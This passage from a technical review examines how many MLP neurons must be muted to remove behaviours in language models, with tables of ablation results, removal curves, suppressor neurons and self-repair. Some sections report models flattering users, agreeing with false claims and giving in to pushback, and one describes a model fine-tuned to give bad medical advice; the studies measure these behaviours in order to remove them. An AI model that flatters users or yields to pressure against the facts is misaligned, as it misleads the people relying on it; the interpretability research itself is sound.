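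These results are for a fully trained model, and a pool that is large enough for one model can be much too small for another. Yao and colleagues estimated, at several points in training, how many top-ranked neurons at the subject's position were needed to pass two tests. Muting the neurons had to remove at least half of the agreement score. Replacing their activations with those from a matched sentence, in which a singular subject became plural or the reverse, had to move the score at least halfway to its value on that sentence. Pythia-1B was already 99% accurate after 2,000 training steps, but it needed about 555 neurons at that point, compared with 42 after 8,000 steps and 31 at the end of training. A pool of 100 would have been large enough at the end but far too small at step 2,000.

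The final counts also ranged from 6 to 255 neurons across ten training runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410M. The run with 255 had a setback late in training.

When the researchers restricted the pool to one position in the text and raised the threshold from 50% to 70%, the neuron count for Pythia-1B went up again at the end of training. They think this is because the final model relies partly on neurons at the position just before the verb, which that pool left out.

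### Overlapping lists and other shortlists

Kim and Park (2026), in *SCoNE*, tested pool size directly, though they strengthened neurons instead of muting them. They wanted models to make better use of retrieved documents when some are irrelevant. For each of 100 questions, they listed the neurons that contributed most to the correct answer and the neurons whose contribution varied most from question to question. They kept only the neurons that appeared on both lists, counted how often each did so across the questions, and multiplied the weights of the five most frequent by seven.

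They normally used the top 50 neurons for each list, but also tried 20 and 80. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions:

| Length of each list | Llama: NQ | Llama: SciQ | Llama: HotpotQA | Qwen: NQ | Qwen: SciQ | Qwen: HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons strengthened | 62.8 | 54.1 | 46.6 | 62.3 | 54.9 | 45.5 |
| 20 | 66.6 | 57.9 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 53.9 | 46.0 |
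| 50 | 66.4 | 57.1 | 52.3 | 63.2 | 56.2 | 47.0 |
| 80 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 50.3 | 62.5 | 53.9 | 46.0 |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lists of 20 and 50 worked about equally well, but most of the gain on NQ and SciQ disappeared with lists of 80. The accuracies at 80 are identical to those Kim and Park report for choosing neurons by variability alone, so both procedures probably picked the same five neurons. This probably happened because longer lists weaken the overlap requirement, until one of the two scores has almost no influence on the result.

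On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, candidate lists of 20 and 80 led to the same five neurons, but lists of 50 led to a different set. Testing only 20 and 80 would have missed the effect of pool size. The number of questions also affected the final set, and on Llama only three of the five neurons stayed the same with 500 or 1,000 questions instead of 100.

An exploratory 2026 blog post illustrates the risk of shortening a candidate list with the wrong score. It examined a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, and divided the model into 1,008 components: 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of 2,368 MLP neurons each. It replaced components' activations with those of the original model rather than muting them. The search kept the 200 components that fine-tuning had changed most, tested each one alone, discarded those that affected answers to science questions too much, and combined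 the rest one at a time. It ended with 17 attention heads and no MLP blocks. Replacing those heads' activations raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, compared with 30 for the original model.

However, the more fine-tuning had changed a component, the less that component tended to affect the behaviour, though the correlation was weak (−0.17). The cut from 1,008 to 200 may therefore have discarded many useful components, and a smaller set might exist among them. A repeat of the search on a Llama model stopped at 5 components under the original limit on changes to the science score and at 14 under a looser limit. Neither result is a count of neurons, since a single block contains thousands of them.

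### Checking whether the count settles

A researcher can find out how much a removal count depends on the pool by drawing the curve again at several pool sizes:

1. Set aside separate prompts for choosing the pool, ranking it and drawing the curve.
2. Form nested pools of, say, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 neurons, so that each contains all the smaller ones.
3. Rank each pool with the more accurate score, and draw its curve with the same replacement values, floor, threshold and values of k.
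4. For each pool, record the lowest score reached, the first and lasting crossings, which neurons were muted at the crossing, and the damage to unrelated tasks.
5. Repeat the largest pool with a different way of forming it, such as a quota per layer in place of a global list.

If the more accurate score comes from muting each neuron alone on each of 300 prompts, the largest pool needs about 480,000 runs. The smaller pools need no further runs for their rankings, because all their neurons are also in the largest pool. Six curves with 12 points each, measured on the same prompts, add about 22,000 runs.

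The count has settled if it stays about the same over several doublings of the pool size, N. If the lowest score keeps falling as the pool grows, the smaller pools were missing supporting neurons. If the count rises with N, the ranking is probably putting irrelevant neurons ahead of supporting ones. A falling count may mean that the larger pool contains stronger supporting neurons. But if performance on unrelated tasks also fell, general-purpose neurons have probably entered the pool.

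The count can settle while the neurons behind it keep changing, for instance when many neurons duplicate each other. *Neural FOXP2* includes a stability measure that can detect this. The researcher draws B new samples from the original prompts, with replacement, selects neurons from each sample, and computes

stability = (1/B) × Σ |S_b ∩ S₀| / |S₀|

Here S₀ is the set selected with the original prompts and S_b is the set from sample b. A stability of 0.9 means that, on average, 90% of the original neurons are selected again. If the count is steady but stability is low, the researcher can reasonably report how many neurons were enough, but not claim that these particular neurons are responsible. If the count never settles, the researcher should report the range of counts and the pool sizes that produced them.

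## How many neurons it has taken in practice

Measured counts range from six neurons for a single choice of word to tens of thousands for whole skills such as solving maths problems. Most of the large counts come from *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested chat models on maths problems (MATH-500) and on writing short Python programs (MBPP+ and HumanEval+, two automatically checked task sets). In the table, the share is the percentage of all the model's MLP neurons.

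| Behaviour and model | Ranking and pool | Score and sample | Neurons muted | Share | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel after "an", Llama 3.1 8B | Shilov and colleagues: groups found with activation times gradient, 30 layers | median KL divergence, 8,000 prompts | 6 | 0.001% | 0 → 4.99 |
| Correcting false claims, Qwen3.5-2B | Liu and colleagues: direct effect, all layers | rate, 200 prompts | 10 | 0.007% | 51.5% → 0% |
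| Giving in to pushback, Qwen3.5-2B | the same | rate, 30 questions | 20 | 0.014% | 36.7% → 0% |
| Giving in to pushback, Qwen3-4B | the same | rate, 30 questions | 50 | 0.014% | 60% → 16.7% |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | Arora and colleagues: RelP, all layers | logit difference, 40 pairs | about 200 | 0.04% | almost all removed |
| Using Python comprehensions, Qwen3-4B | Wang and colleagues: RACE, 10 per layer | programs containing one, 378 tasks | 360 | 0.10% | 55 → 16 |
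| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | RACE, 50 per layer | accuracy, 500 problems | 1,600 | 0.35% | 50.4% → 8.8% |
| Python programs, Qwen3-4B | RACE, 0.50% of each layer | accuracy, 164 tasks (HumanEval+) | about 1,750 | 0.50% | 83.5% → 40.2% |
| Python programs, Qwen3-4B | RACE, 0.75% of each layer | accuracy, 378 tasks (MBPP+) | about 2,630 | 0.75% | 82.3% → 33.9% |
| Maths, OLMo 3.1 32B | RACE, 5% of each layer | accuracy, 500 problems | about 88,500 | 5% | about 86% → 6.7% |

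The rows don't share a threshold, and several of the counts are the sizes that the researchers chose to test. A smaller set of neurons might have had the same effect in any of those cases.

### Steps in a small chat model

Liu and colleagues looked for the neurons behind flattery by comparing prompts containing a wrong claim with matched prompts containing the right one. They scored each neuron by its direct effect on the margin between "No" and "Yes", calculated from the change in its activation between the two prompts. They call this score signed importance, but they combine it across prompts as a root mean square, which discards the sign. This ranks neurons only by the size of their effect, so neurons that suppress flattery could be near the top.

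With no neurons muted, Qwen3.5-2B corrected the user on 14 of the 16 prompts that contained a false claim. Muting the top neuron lowered this to 13, and also muting the second lowered it to 9. Adding the third and fourth made no difference, adding the fifth lowered it to 4, and it stayed at 4 up to the tenth. At a threshold of one half, the removal count is 5.

Muting the first neuron alone flipped one prompt, muting the second alone flipped two, and muting both flipped five. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons cooperate, which may be true, but neurons whose effects add up would produce the same pattern. Suppose five prompts have margins of 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3, and that muting the first neuron lowers every margin by 0.5 and muting the second lowers every margin by 0.9. Muting the first then flips one prompt, muting the second flips two, and muting both lowers every margin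 by 1.4 and flips all five. In Qwen3-4B, where the researchers measured margins for pairs of neurons, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by only about 2%.

The third and fourth neurons may likewise have lowered the margins without pushing any prompt past zero.

The researchers repeated the test on five random halves of the 16 prompts. The drops again came at two and five neurons, but the levels don't fit the first run. If the model corrects 14 of the 16 prompts, it must correct at least six of any eight, but the reported average before muting is 5.6. The prompts or the scoring must have differed, so the evidence is stronger for where the drops occur than for the levels before and after them.

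### When two behaviours share neurons

Muting ten neurons had a larger effect on 200 prompts from TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions. The model corrected 103 of them before muting and none afterwards. Judging from 200 prompts, the true correction rate after muting is unlikely to be above about 1.5%.

The muted model may still make some of the lost corrections, but later in its answer. When asked to confirm that the capital of France is London, it agreed, then wrote that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. A score based on the first word would count this as agreement, but someone reading the whole answer might not.

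In the pushback test, the model first answered a factual question correctly, and the user then asked whether it was sure and suggested a wrong answer. Muting 20 neurons stopped the model from giving in on any of the 30 questions. But the model needs the first ten of those neurons to correct false claims, so muting neurons in this order can't remove the flattery without also affecting the corrections.

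Liu and colleagues explain both effects by a single function, second-guessing in the presence of a false statement. It leads the model to correct a false statement that the user makes first, but to doubt itself if it has already given the right answer. Consistent with this explanation, doubling the output of the ten neurons raised corrections on the same 200 prompts from 52% to 88%.

A simpler explanation is that the neurons affect how readily the model starts an answer with "Yes". The ranking selected them for their effect on the margin between "No" and "Yes", and the muted model said "Yes" in both situations. This meant flattering the user by agreeing that London is the capital of France, but keeping its earlier answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Rewording the pushback could separate the two explanations. If the user asked "Were you wrong?", a model that merely tended to say "Yes"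 would give in, while a model that had stopped second-guessing itself would not.

In Qwen3-4B, muting 50 neurons lowered the rate of giving in from 60% to 16.7% (5 of 30 questions). The 95% Wilson interval is 7% to 34%, so the model may still give in on as many as a third of questions. Fifty neurons are about the same share of this model as 20 are of the smaller one. The two models also come from different generations of Qwen and had different fine-tuning, so we can't conclude from them that larger models spread the behaviour more widely.

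Liu and colleagues also report that a small set of neurons affects how a model words its refusals more than whether it refuses.

Muting the top 50 neurons had no effect on six other behaviours in Qwen3-4B, including choosing a language, recalling facts, using tools and writing code instead of an explanation. Muting 200 neurons still didn't change the language, and it changed at most one of 16 answers for factual recall. The researchers think their method works only when two conditions hold: fine-tuning has trained the model to go against a tendency from pretraining, and MLP neurons carry most of the opposing signal.

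The first condition is too strict as a general rule about neurons. Models learn subject–verb agreement in pretraining, and Arora and colleagues removed nearly all of it with about 200 neurons. The failures may have more to do with the ranking, which counts only direct effects on the first word of the answer and so misses nearly everything that matters for a behaviour such as writing code.

### A gradual decline in programming ability

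Wang and colleagues got a very different result for code in another version of Qwen3-4B. Their ranking looks at every token of the answer. For each token, it measures how much a neuron contributes to its own block's output m:

eᵢ = hᵢ (wᵢ · m) / ‖m‖

Here ‖m‖ is the length of m. The scores of a block's neurons add up to ‖m‖, so each score is the neuron's share of that length. A neuron whose contribution opposes the rest of the block's gets a negative score. The researchers averaged these scores over 98,560 tokens that the model generated while solving the MBPP+ tasks. They then subtracted a margin for uncertainty so that neurons with erratic contributions ranked lower.

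Scores are higher in later layers, so they ranked the neurons within each layer and muted the same share everywhere. They also skipped neurons that scored highly on Wikipedia text, which removes many general-purpose neurons. These are the results, with the counts calculated from the model's 36 layers of 9,728 neurons:

| Share muted in each layer | Neurons, approximately | HumanEval+ | Retention | MBPP+ | Retention |
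|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.54% | 1.00 | 82.28% | 1.00 |
| 0.10% | 350 | 82.93% | 0.99 | 75.93% | 0.92 |
| 0.25% | 875 | 75.61% | 0.91 | 64.29% | 0.78 |
| 0.50% | 1,750 | 40.24% | 0.48 | 59.26% | 0.72 |
| 0.75% | 2,630 | 23.17% | 0.28 | 33.86% | 0.41 |
| 1.00% | 3,500 | 1.22% | 0.01 | 3.17% | 0.04 |

Half the starting score is 41.77% on HumanEval+ and 41.14% on MBPP+. In the tested settings, scores first fell below these levels with 0.50% of neurons muted for HumanEval+ and 0.75% for MBPP+. Linear interpolation puts the crossings at about 0.49% and 0.68%, or roughly 1,710 and 2,380 neurons.

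The HumanEval+ crossing is uncertain. A score of 40.24% is 66 of 164 tasks, and three more solved tasks would have put it above the halfway line. With so few tasks, chance alone could easily move the crossing to the next number of neurons tested. The MBPP+ crossing is clearer, but HumanEval+ is the fairer test because the researchers used MBPP+ tasks, and no HumanEval+ tasks, to rank the neurons.

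The decline is gradual in that it is spread over more than one of the tested budgets, partly because different tasks depend on different neurons. The scoring also matters, because a program passes only if every important choice in it is right. If a program needs 100 correct choices in a row, an error rate of 0.1% per choice gives a pass rate of about 90%, 1% gives 37% and 3% gives 5%. Accuracy can therefore collapse while individual predictions get only moderately worse. At the 1% budget, perplexity on MBPP+ had risen by 77%, a substantial change but much smaller than the fall in accuracy from 82% to 3%.

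Muting the same 3,500 neurons mostly damaged the model's ability to code. Its score on general-knowledge questions stayed at about 82%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by less than 3%. However, its score on the MATH-500 maths benchmark fell from 94.4% to 85.4%.

### How the choice of neurons changed these counts

The filter for general-purpose neurons greatly increases the number that must be muted. Without it, muting five neurons per layer, or 180 in total, reduced the HumanEval+ score from 83.5% to zero. Complete removal on the same tasks required more than 2,600 neurons with the filter.

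The lower count is misleading, however. After the same muting, the model still solved 74% of the MBPP+ tasks, so it could still write Python. Perhaps it had lost something specific to the format of HumanEval+, where the prompt supplies the beginning of a function. It had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, and its perplexity on Wikipedia was more than eight times as high as before.

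Wang and colleagues compared several rankings at the 1% budget, using the same kind of filter for each. AMC is a set of maths competition questions.

| Ranking | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons muted | 82.3% | 83.5% | 94.4% | 87.3% |
| RACE | 3.2% | 1.2% | 85.4% | 75.1% |
| RACE without the uncertainty margin | 5.8% | 2.4% | 86.4% | 63.4% |
| Average activation | 11.4% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 72.1% |
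| Activation times gradient | 23.8% | 19.5% | 79.2% | 46.3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.0% | 3.1% | 61.4% | 35.1% |
| RACE average divided by its standard deviation | 83.3% | 84.8% | 93.8% | 69.4% |

The last ranking divides by the standard deviation, which favours neurons whose contribution is tiny but steady, so muting them does little. A researcher who had tried only that ranking might have concluded that 3,500 neurons are irrelevant to programming.

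Ranking neurons by average activation worked surprisingly well, given how badly activation size had worked for Shilov and colleagues. The filter may explain this, because it excludes many of the general-purpose neurons that such a ranking puts at the top.

The researchers also tried scoring neurons on only the first token of each answer. Muting 1% of the neurons in each layer then left MBPP+ at 70.4% and HumanEval+ at 76.8%. They attribute this to having fewer observations, one per task instead of about 260. The first token of an answer also probably depends little on how to write the program. Either way, the result supports the suspicion that Liu and colleagues found no effect on code because they ranked neurons by their influence on the first word.

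### Narrow habits and broad skills

In the same model, changing a habit of style, the use of Python comprehensions, took fewer neurons. A comprehension is an expression that builds a list or similar collection in one line, and a programmer can always write a loop instead. Wang and colleagues ranked neurons on 1,000 Python statements containing comprehensions and muted the top ten in each layer. The number of MBPP+ solutions with a comprehension fell from 55 to 16. Muting ten neurons per layer from the general programming ranking lowered it only to 44, so the effect depended on which neurons were muted.

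It is less clear that the model had merely changed its style. Of the 16 solutions that still used a comprehension, 87.5% passed the tests, compared with 92.7% before. But the 87.5% figure leaves out solutions where the model tried to write a comprehension and failed. The researchers print five examples of the muted model's code, all wrong. In one, meant to square every number in a list, the model wrote the brackets of a comprehension but left out the part that loops over the list. Another has no comprehension and is missing a closing parenthesis. At least some of these neurons seem to help the model write valid Python.

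Results for maths differ widely between models. Muting 0.35% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by more than four fifths. In Qwen3-4B, muting 1% lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 29%. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has nearly 1.8 million MLP neurons, muting 1% lowered accuracy only from about 86% to 56.8%.

This isn't good evidence that larger models need a larger share, though. The three models had different training, and the untouched Llama solved only half the problems, so it may have been close to failing on many of those it did solve. The OLMo result also varied with the test, and on AMC the 1% budget was enough to cut accuracy from 79.9% to 14.2%.

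### Plateaus and sudden collapse

A curve can also stay nearly flat as several neurons are muted and then drop sharply. The six neurons behind "an" are a good example because Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of keeping or muting them, with almost everything else in the six layers muted. Their score is KL divergence, so their curve rises as the behaviour disappears.

With all six neurons active, the divergence was 0.06. Muting four of them, which left one active in layer 14 and one in layer 5, raised it only to 0.07. Muting the layer 5 neuron next raised it to 0.68, and muting the layer 14 neuron last raised it to 4.56.

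Starting with the neuron in layer 14 gives a different curve. Muting it alone has almost no effect, although it is the strongest of the six when only one remains active. Muting the neurons in layers 5 and 12 as well raises the divergence above 0.7, the threshold at which the researchers count a group of neurons as necessary. Reaching that threshold takes three neurons in this order and six in the other, although both orders use the same six neurons and the same prompts.

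Shilov and colleagues compare the group to redundant voting. Several neurons push towards words that start with a vowel, and the push is larger than it needs to be, so losing one vote rarely changes the result. The neurons needn't respond to each other for this to happen. Suppose the margin for the right word starts at 8 and each of six neurons contributes 2. If the model chooses between two words, the margin m gives the right one a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ):

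| Neurons muted | Margin | Probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 6 | −4 | 0.018 |

The margin falls in a straight line, but the probability barely changes when the first two neurons are muted, then drops sharply. Plotting both shows whether the plateau comes only from converting logits to probabilities. If the margin itself stays flat and then drops, the neurons substitute for one another, or a later part of the model responds only once their combined effect falls below some level.

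The group of seven neurons that copies names has no such spare capacity. Its curve would show one large step when the one critical neuron was muted, and that neuron's place in the ranking would determine whether the step came early or late.

### How common small sets are

The six-neuron result is not typical. Shilov and colleagues searched for small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using ten million prompts and tested the groups on millions of other prompts. They counted a group as explaining a prompt if it passed the removal and keep-only tests in at least one layer that mattered for the prediction.

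When groups could contain up to 128 neurons, only 10.3% of the prompts had a group that passed. With a limit of 16 neurons, 6.7% did. When the researchers required one group to pass in at least 12 layers together, 3.3% did.

Even 10.3% is generous, since randomly shuffled groups in the smaller run covered about 3%. Explaining a prompt here means accounting for the contribution of one or more layers, which may be a small part of the whole prediction.

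The remaining 90% of prompts could still depend on small groups of neurons that the search missed. The search covered only the last position in the text, so it couldn't find a group that reads a number at one position and uses it at another. It also needed many prompts on which the same neurons mattered, so it was more likely to find frequent patterns.

The groups the search found mostly have narrow functions. When a language model classified the groups from one run by function, it put 42% under completing common phrases such as "each other" and only 4% under retrieving or computing something. The small sets that Korznikov and colleagues found in their specially built sparse model were also for predicting single words. Nothing in these results suggests that muting a handful of neurons is usually enough to remove a habit that appears across many kinds of conversation.

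### Skills added by fine-tuning

Specialised models are useful test cases because researchers can often compare them with the version from before fine-tuning. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared medical models with the general ones they came from. They identified neurons that are active on medical articles and zeroed them in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Muting the top 1% of these neurons lowered performance on medical tests by 20% on average, muting the top 5% lowered it by 62.6%, and muting all of them lowered it by 93%.

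The percentages are shares of the identified neurons, not of the whole model, so they aren't comparable with the budgets in RACE. They also don't show that the neurons are specific to medicine, since many of them would probably be active on any English text.

Medical fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on ten medical tests from 74.4% to 80.2%. If the average drop of 20% applied to this model, muting the top 1% of neurons would lower its score to about 60% (if the drop is in percentage points) or 64% (if it is relative), well below its score before fine-tuning.

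Fine-tuning had made a much larger difference in Llama 3 8B, raising its average score from 25.3% to 72.4%. A relative drop of 62.6% would leave about 27%, close to the original level, but that wouldn't show that muting the top 5% undoes the fine-tuning. The original Llama gave answers in a valid format only about 55% of the time, so part of its low score had little to do with medical knowledge. The muted model could reach a similar score by losing the knowledge and keeping the format.

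A more direct test would use fine-tuning to add a behaviour that the original model doesn't show, such as ending every answer with a particular phrase. The researcher would then mute neurons in ranked order until the score returned to the original model's level.

Even then, the count might not match the number of neurons that fine-tuning changed. Tanwar and colleagues found that largely the same neurons were active on medical text in the medical models and their originals. Liu and colleagues compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after it became a chat model. All the changes above their size threshold were in the attention blocks, and none of the 50 neurons their method picked out had changed that much. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly sends new signals through neurons formed during pretraining.

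When Tanwar and colleagues looked at the direction of the weight changes instead of their size, they found that the changes differed most from the original weights in the matrices that control MLP activations. Fine-tuning may therefore slightly change what many neurons respond to, in ways that a size threshold misses. If it mostly reuses existing neurons instead, muting them would remove both the new behaviour and whatever those neurons did before.

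## Why muting more neurons can bring the behaviour back

A removal curve can fall and then rise, sometimes until the behaviour is as strong as it was before any muting. The neurons muted later in the ranking may be ones that suppress the behaviour, or the earlier muting may have changed what the remaining neurons do. The rise may also come from how the researcher measured the behaviour.

### Suppressor neurons in the list

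In the Sydney example, muting the four supporting neurons lowers the margin from 3.0 to −1.6. The two suppressors contribute −0.6 and −1.5, so muting them as well raises the margin to 0.5, and the model agrees with the user again.

Each neuron keeps the same role throughout. When contributions add up exactly, each step changes the margin by the contribution of the neuron just muted, so the rebound can't be larger than the suppressors' combined contribution, 2.1 in this example. Muting all the supporting neurons first gives the deepest dip and therefore the largest rebound, so a large rebound can mean that the ranking was good but the researcher muted neurons too far down it.

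Shilov and colleagues found a pair of suppressor neurons in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B. After the words "we could conceivably give", the model gives "fractions" a probability of 0.21. Muting both neurons raises it to 0.74, which multiplies the odds by about 11 (a rise of 2.4 on the logit scale). This is only one prompt, but they report that the pair consistently lowers the probability of "fraction".

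Such groups seem fairly common. The language model that classified the groups by function put 19.5% of them under token suppression, though Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate. Their KL divergence score can't distinguish suppressors from supporting neurons, because it rises whether muting makes a word more or less likely. A curve drawn with that score wouldn't show a rebound of this kind.

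Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, deliberately searched for suppressors. They used four kinds of multiple-choice task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. With integrated gradients, they estimated how much each MLP neuron raised the probability of the correct option relative to the other three. They asked every question in three versions with the options shuffled, to reduce the effect of lucky guesses on the scores. They called the neurons with the highest scores "good" and those with the lowest "bad".

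Zeroing only bad neurons raised accuracy by an average of 10.8% in Llama 2 7B, 19.3% in Baichuan 2 7B and 3.7% in Llama 2 13B. These are relative gains, so a rise of 10.8% would take a model from 50% to about 55%. Changing random neurons to try to improve the models raised accuracy by less than 1% on average. The researchers changed only 100 neurons at a time, which they chose using five examples per task and tested on 100 other examples.

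Li and colleagues also found that the same neuron can help with one task and hurt another. Whether a neuron is a suppressor therefore depends on the behaviour score used, and a list of suppressors for one behaviour must be tested before it is reused for another.

The score used to rank neurons matters for the same reason. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) ranked neurons by how much they raised the model's highest logit, whether or not that logit belonged to the right answer, then zeroed the top-ranked neurons in a single layer. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 75.2% to 82.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 63.5% to 66.8% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points.

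A neuron that makes the model more confident in whatever answer it already favours will score highly on this ranking. If that answer is often wrong, the neuron also lowers accuracy, so a removal curve for accuracy would rise from the first neurons muted.

Ali and colleagues didn't find this in every layer. In some layers, zeroing the top-ranked neurons reduced accuracy. They tried zeroing several shares of each layer's neurons, from 5% upwards, and kept the combination of layer and share that gave the highest accuracy on about ten questions. They measured the gains on separate test questions, so the gains aren't just luck in the search, but they describe the best layer found, not a typical one. Even the smallest share, 5% of a layer in this Llama model, is about 717 neurons, so many of the deleted neurons may have had no harmful effect.

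### Opposing neurons in preference training

A study of toxic language shows how evenly neurons can divide between those that promote a behaviour and those that suppress it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a model to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. An earlier explanation was that DPO reduces toxicity by turning down a few toxic neurons. In *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found that such neurons explained only 31.8% of the reduction, measured along a direction in the residual stream that a probe uses to recognise toxic text.

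Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, extended the work to four models and measured the toxicity of the generated text. They set the activations of the 256 neurons whose write vectors pointed most strongly in the toxic direction to their post-DPO averages. This reproduced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The 31.8% isn't directly comparable because it measures a share of the change in an internal signal.

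DPO had slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the MLP blocks. Between 52% and 58% of neurons had moved so as to reduce the toxic signal, and the rest had moved the other way. To see what muting would do, we need the sign of each neuron's activation as well as the direction of its write vector:

| Direction of write vector | Activation | Direct contribution to toxicity | Effect of zeroing on that contribution |
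|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | positive | raises it | lowers toxicity |
| Toxic | negative | lowers it | raises toxicity |
| Anti-toxic | positive | lowers it | raises toxicity |
| Anti-toxic | negative | raises it | lowers toxicity |

Ranking neurons only by their write vectors would misclassify toxic neurons with negative activations as supporting neurons. These neurons reduce toxicity, so muting them would make the model more toxic. DPO made their activations more negative, which strengthened their effect against toxicity.

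How much the suppressors matter varies between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yang and colleagues first copied DPO's changes to the toxicity-raising neurons that it had turned down. The toxicity score fell only from 0.496 to 0.465. Strengthening the suppressors as well lowered it to 0.278. In GPT-2 Medium, the first step accounted for most of the drop, lowering the score from 0.545 to 0.216, and the second lowered it to 0.139. Each step's share of the drop depends partly on which comes first, but in a model like this Llama, muting toxic neurons would probably have removed much less toxicity than DPO did.

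Copying only the helpful changes in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral 7B reduced toxicity more than DPO did. The neurons that DPO moved in the wrong direction may have cancelled some of its effect. However, the edited models did slightly worse than the DPO versions on a measure of general text quality.

### When muting changes what other neurons do

So far, we have assumed that each neuron's contribution stays the same regardless of which other neurons are muted. In a real model, muting one component can make later components partly compensate, which researchers call self-repair.

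Ahmad and colleagues review the earlier explanations. McDougall and colleagues found an attention head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses whatever token the model is predicting. Muting a component that supports the prediction leaves this head with less to suppress, so some of the lost score comes back. In the most systematic earlier study, Rushing and Nanda found late MLP neurons that oppose an upstream attention head, and do so less when that head is ablated. They attributed another part of self-repair to the rescaling step, and concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

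Rescaling can raise the curve even if none of the muted neurons suppressed the behaviour. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. If muting a neuron makes that vector a fifth shorter, the division leaves what remains 25% larger than before, and a margin of 1.0 becomes 1.25. However, dividing by a positive number can't turn a negative margin positive, so this step alone can't make a model start agreeing with the user again.

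Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation they measured was already present before ablation. They set an upstream neuron to different doses on the scale described earlier, from +1 (its normal value) through the midpoint at 0 to −1 (its value on the matched prompt). At each dose, they measured how much a downstream component contributed to the margin for the right answer. They describe the result with a straight line:

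E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose, and "own" is the component's contribution when the upstream neuron carries no information about the answer. The slope γ describes how the component responds to the upstream signal. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the signal less when the signal shrinks. A component with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

A hypothetical counterweight neuron with own = 0.5 and γ = −2 contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 in the clean model, so it counts as a strong suppressor in a signed ranking. At λ = 0 it contributes +0.5, which makes it a supporting neuron, so the original ranking is no longer accurate.

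To see the effect on the curve, suppose the upstream neuron contributes 3λ directly and the rest of the model adds 1.0:

| Muted | Margin if the upstream neuron goes first | Margin if the counterweight goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the example, muting the upstream neuron sets λ to 0, and muting the counterweight removes its contribution E. Muting the upstream neuron removes a direct contribution of 3.0 but lowers the margin by only 1.0, because the counterweight no longer reduces the margin. Muting the counterweight then lowers the margin further, although muting it first would have raised the margin by 1.5.

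A strong counterweight can also make the curve rise. If the upstream neuron directly contributed only 1.5 to the margin, muting it would remove that amount, but the counterweight's response would add 2.0, so the margin would rise by 0.5. A ranking by direct effect would still list the upstream neuron as supporting the behaviour.

Relays can cause a later rise in the margin. A relay with own = −0.5 and γ = 0.9 contributes +0.4 in the clean model, so even an accurate signed ranking will include it among the neurons to mute. Once the upstream neuron is at λ = 0, the relay contributes −0.5, so muting it raises the margin.

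### How well the counterweight law holds

Ahmad and colleagues studied four chat models, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, they chose components whose write vectors promoted or suppressed words such as "true" or "fake". Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were directions inside attention heads. Of the 81 components that an upstream neuron could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

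A curved relationship can also have a non-zero slope, so a better test of straightness is how well the lines predict the results at two doses, +½ and −½, that the researchers left out when fitting them. The predictions were typically off by about 9% of a component's range, but for a few of the 68 components, a single line explained less than a fifth of the variation. The 52-to-16 split is also weak evidence about neurons in general, because the researchers selected components for their connection to words about truth.

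The invented counterweight changes sign at the midpoint, but the strongest real ones generally don't. These values come from the fitted lines, averaged over true and false statements:

| Component | own | γ | E(+1) | E(0) | E(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 27 | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Gemma, layer 38 | −0.20 | −0.65 | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
| Mistral, layer 31 | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.39 | about 0 |
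| Llama, layer 23 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | +0.017 |

The Gemma neuron becomes important once the upstream signal is reversed. At λ = −1, the model still judged true statements correctly with an average margin of 1.55, and replacing this neuron's activation reduced the margin to 1.08. The Qwen neuron was still a suppressor at the same λ, and replacing its activation raised the margin from 1.12 to 1.50.

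Muting a list of supporting neurons can cause a rebound if some of them switch to opposing the behaviour, but changes in that direction are smaller in these data. One relay in layer 22 of Mistral goes from +0.003 to −0.012 at the midpoint, too little to notice on a removal curve. Larger reversals occur at more extreme doses, which zeroing can produce. A Qwen neuron associated with "yes" contributed +0.16 on true statements and +0.49 on false ones in the clean model, but −0.25 and −0.17 at λ = −3. The straight line no longer holds at that dose, so a researcher would have to measure such a reversal directly.

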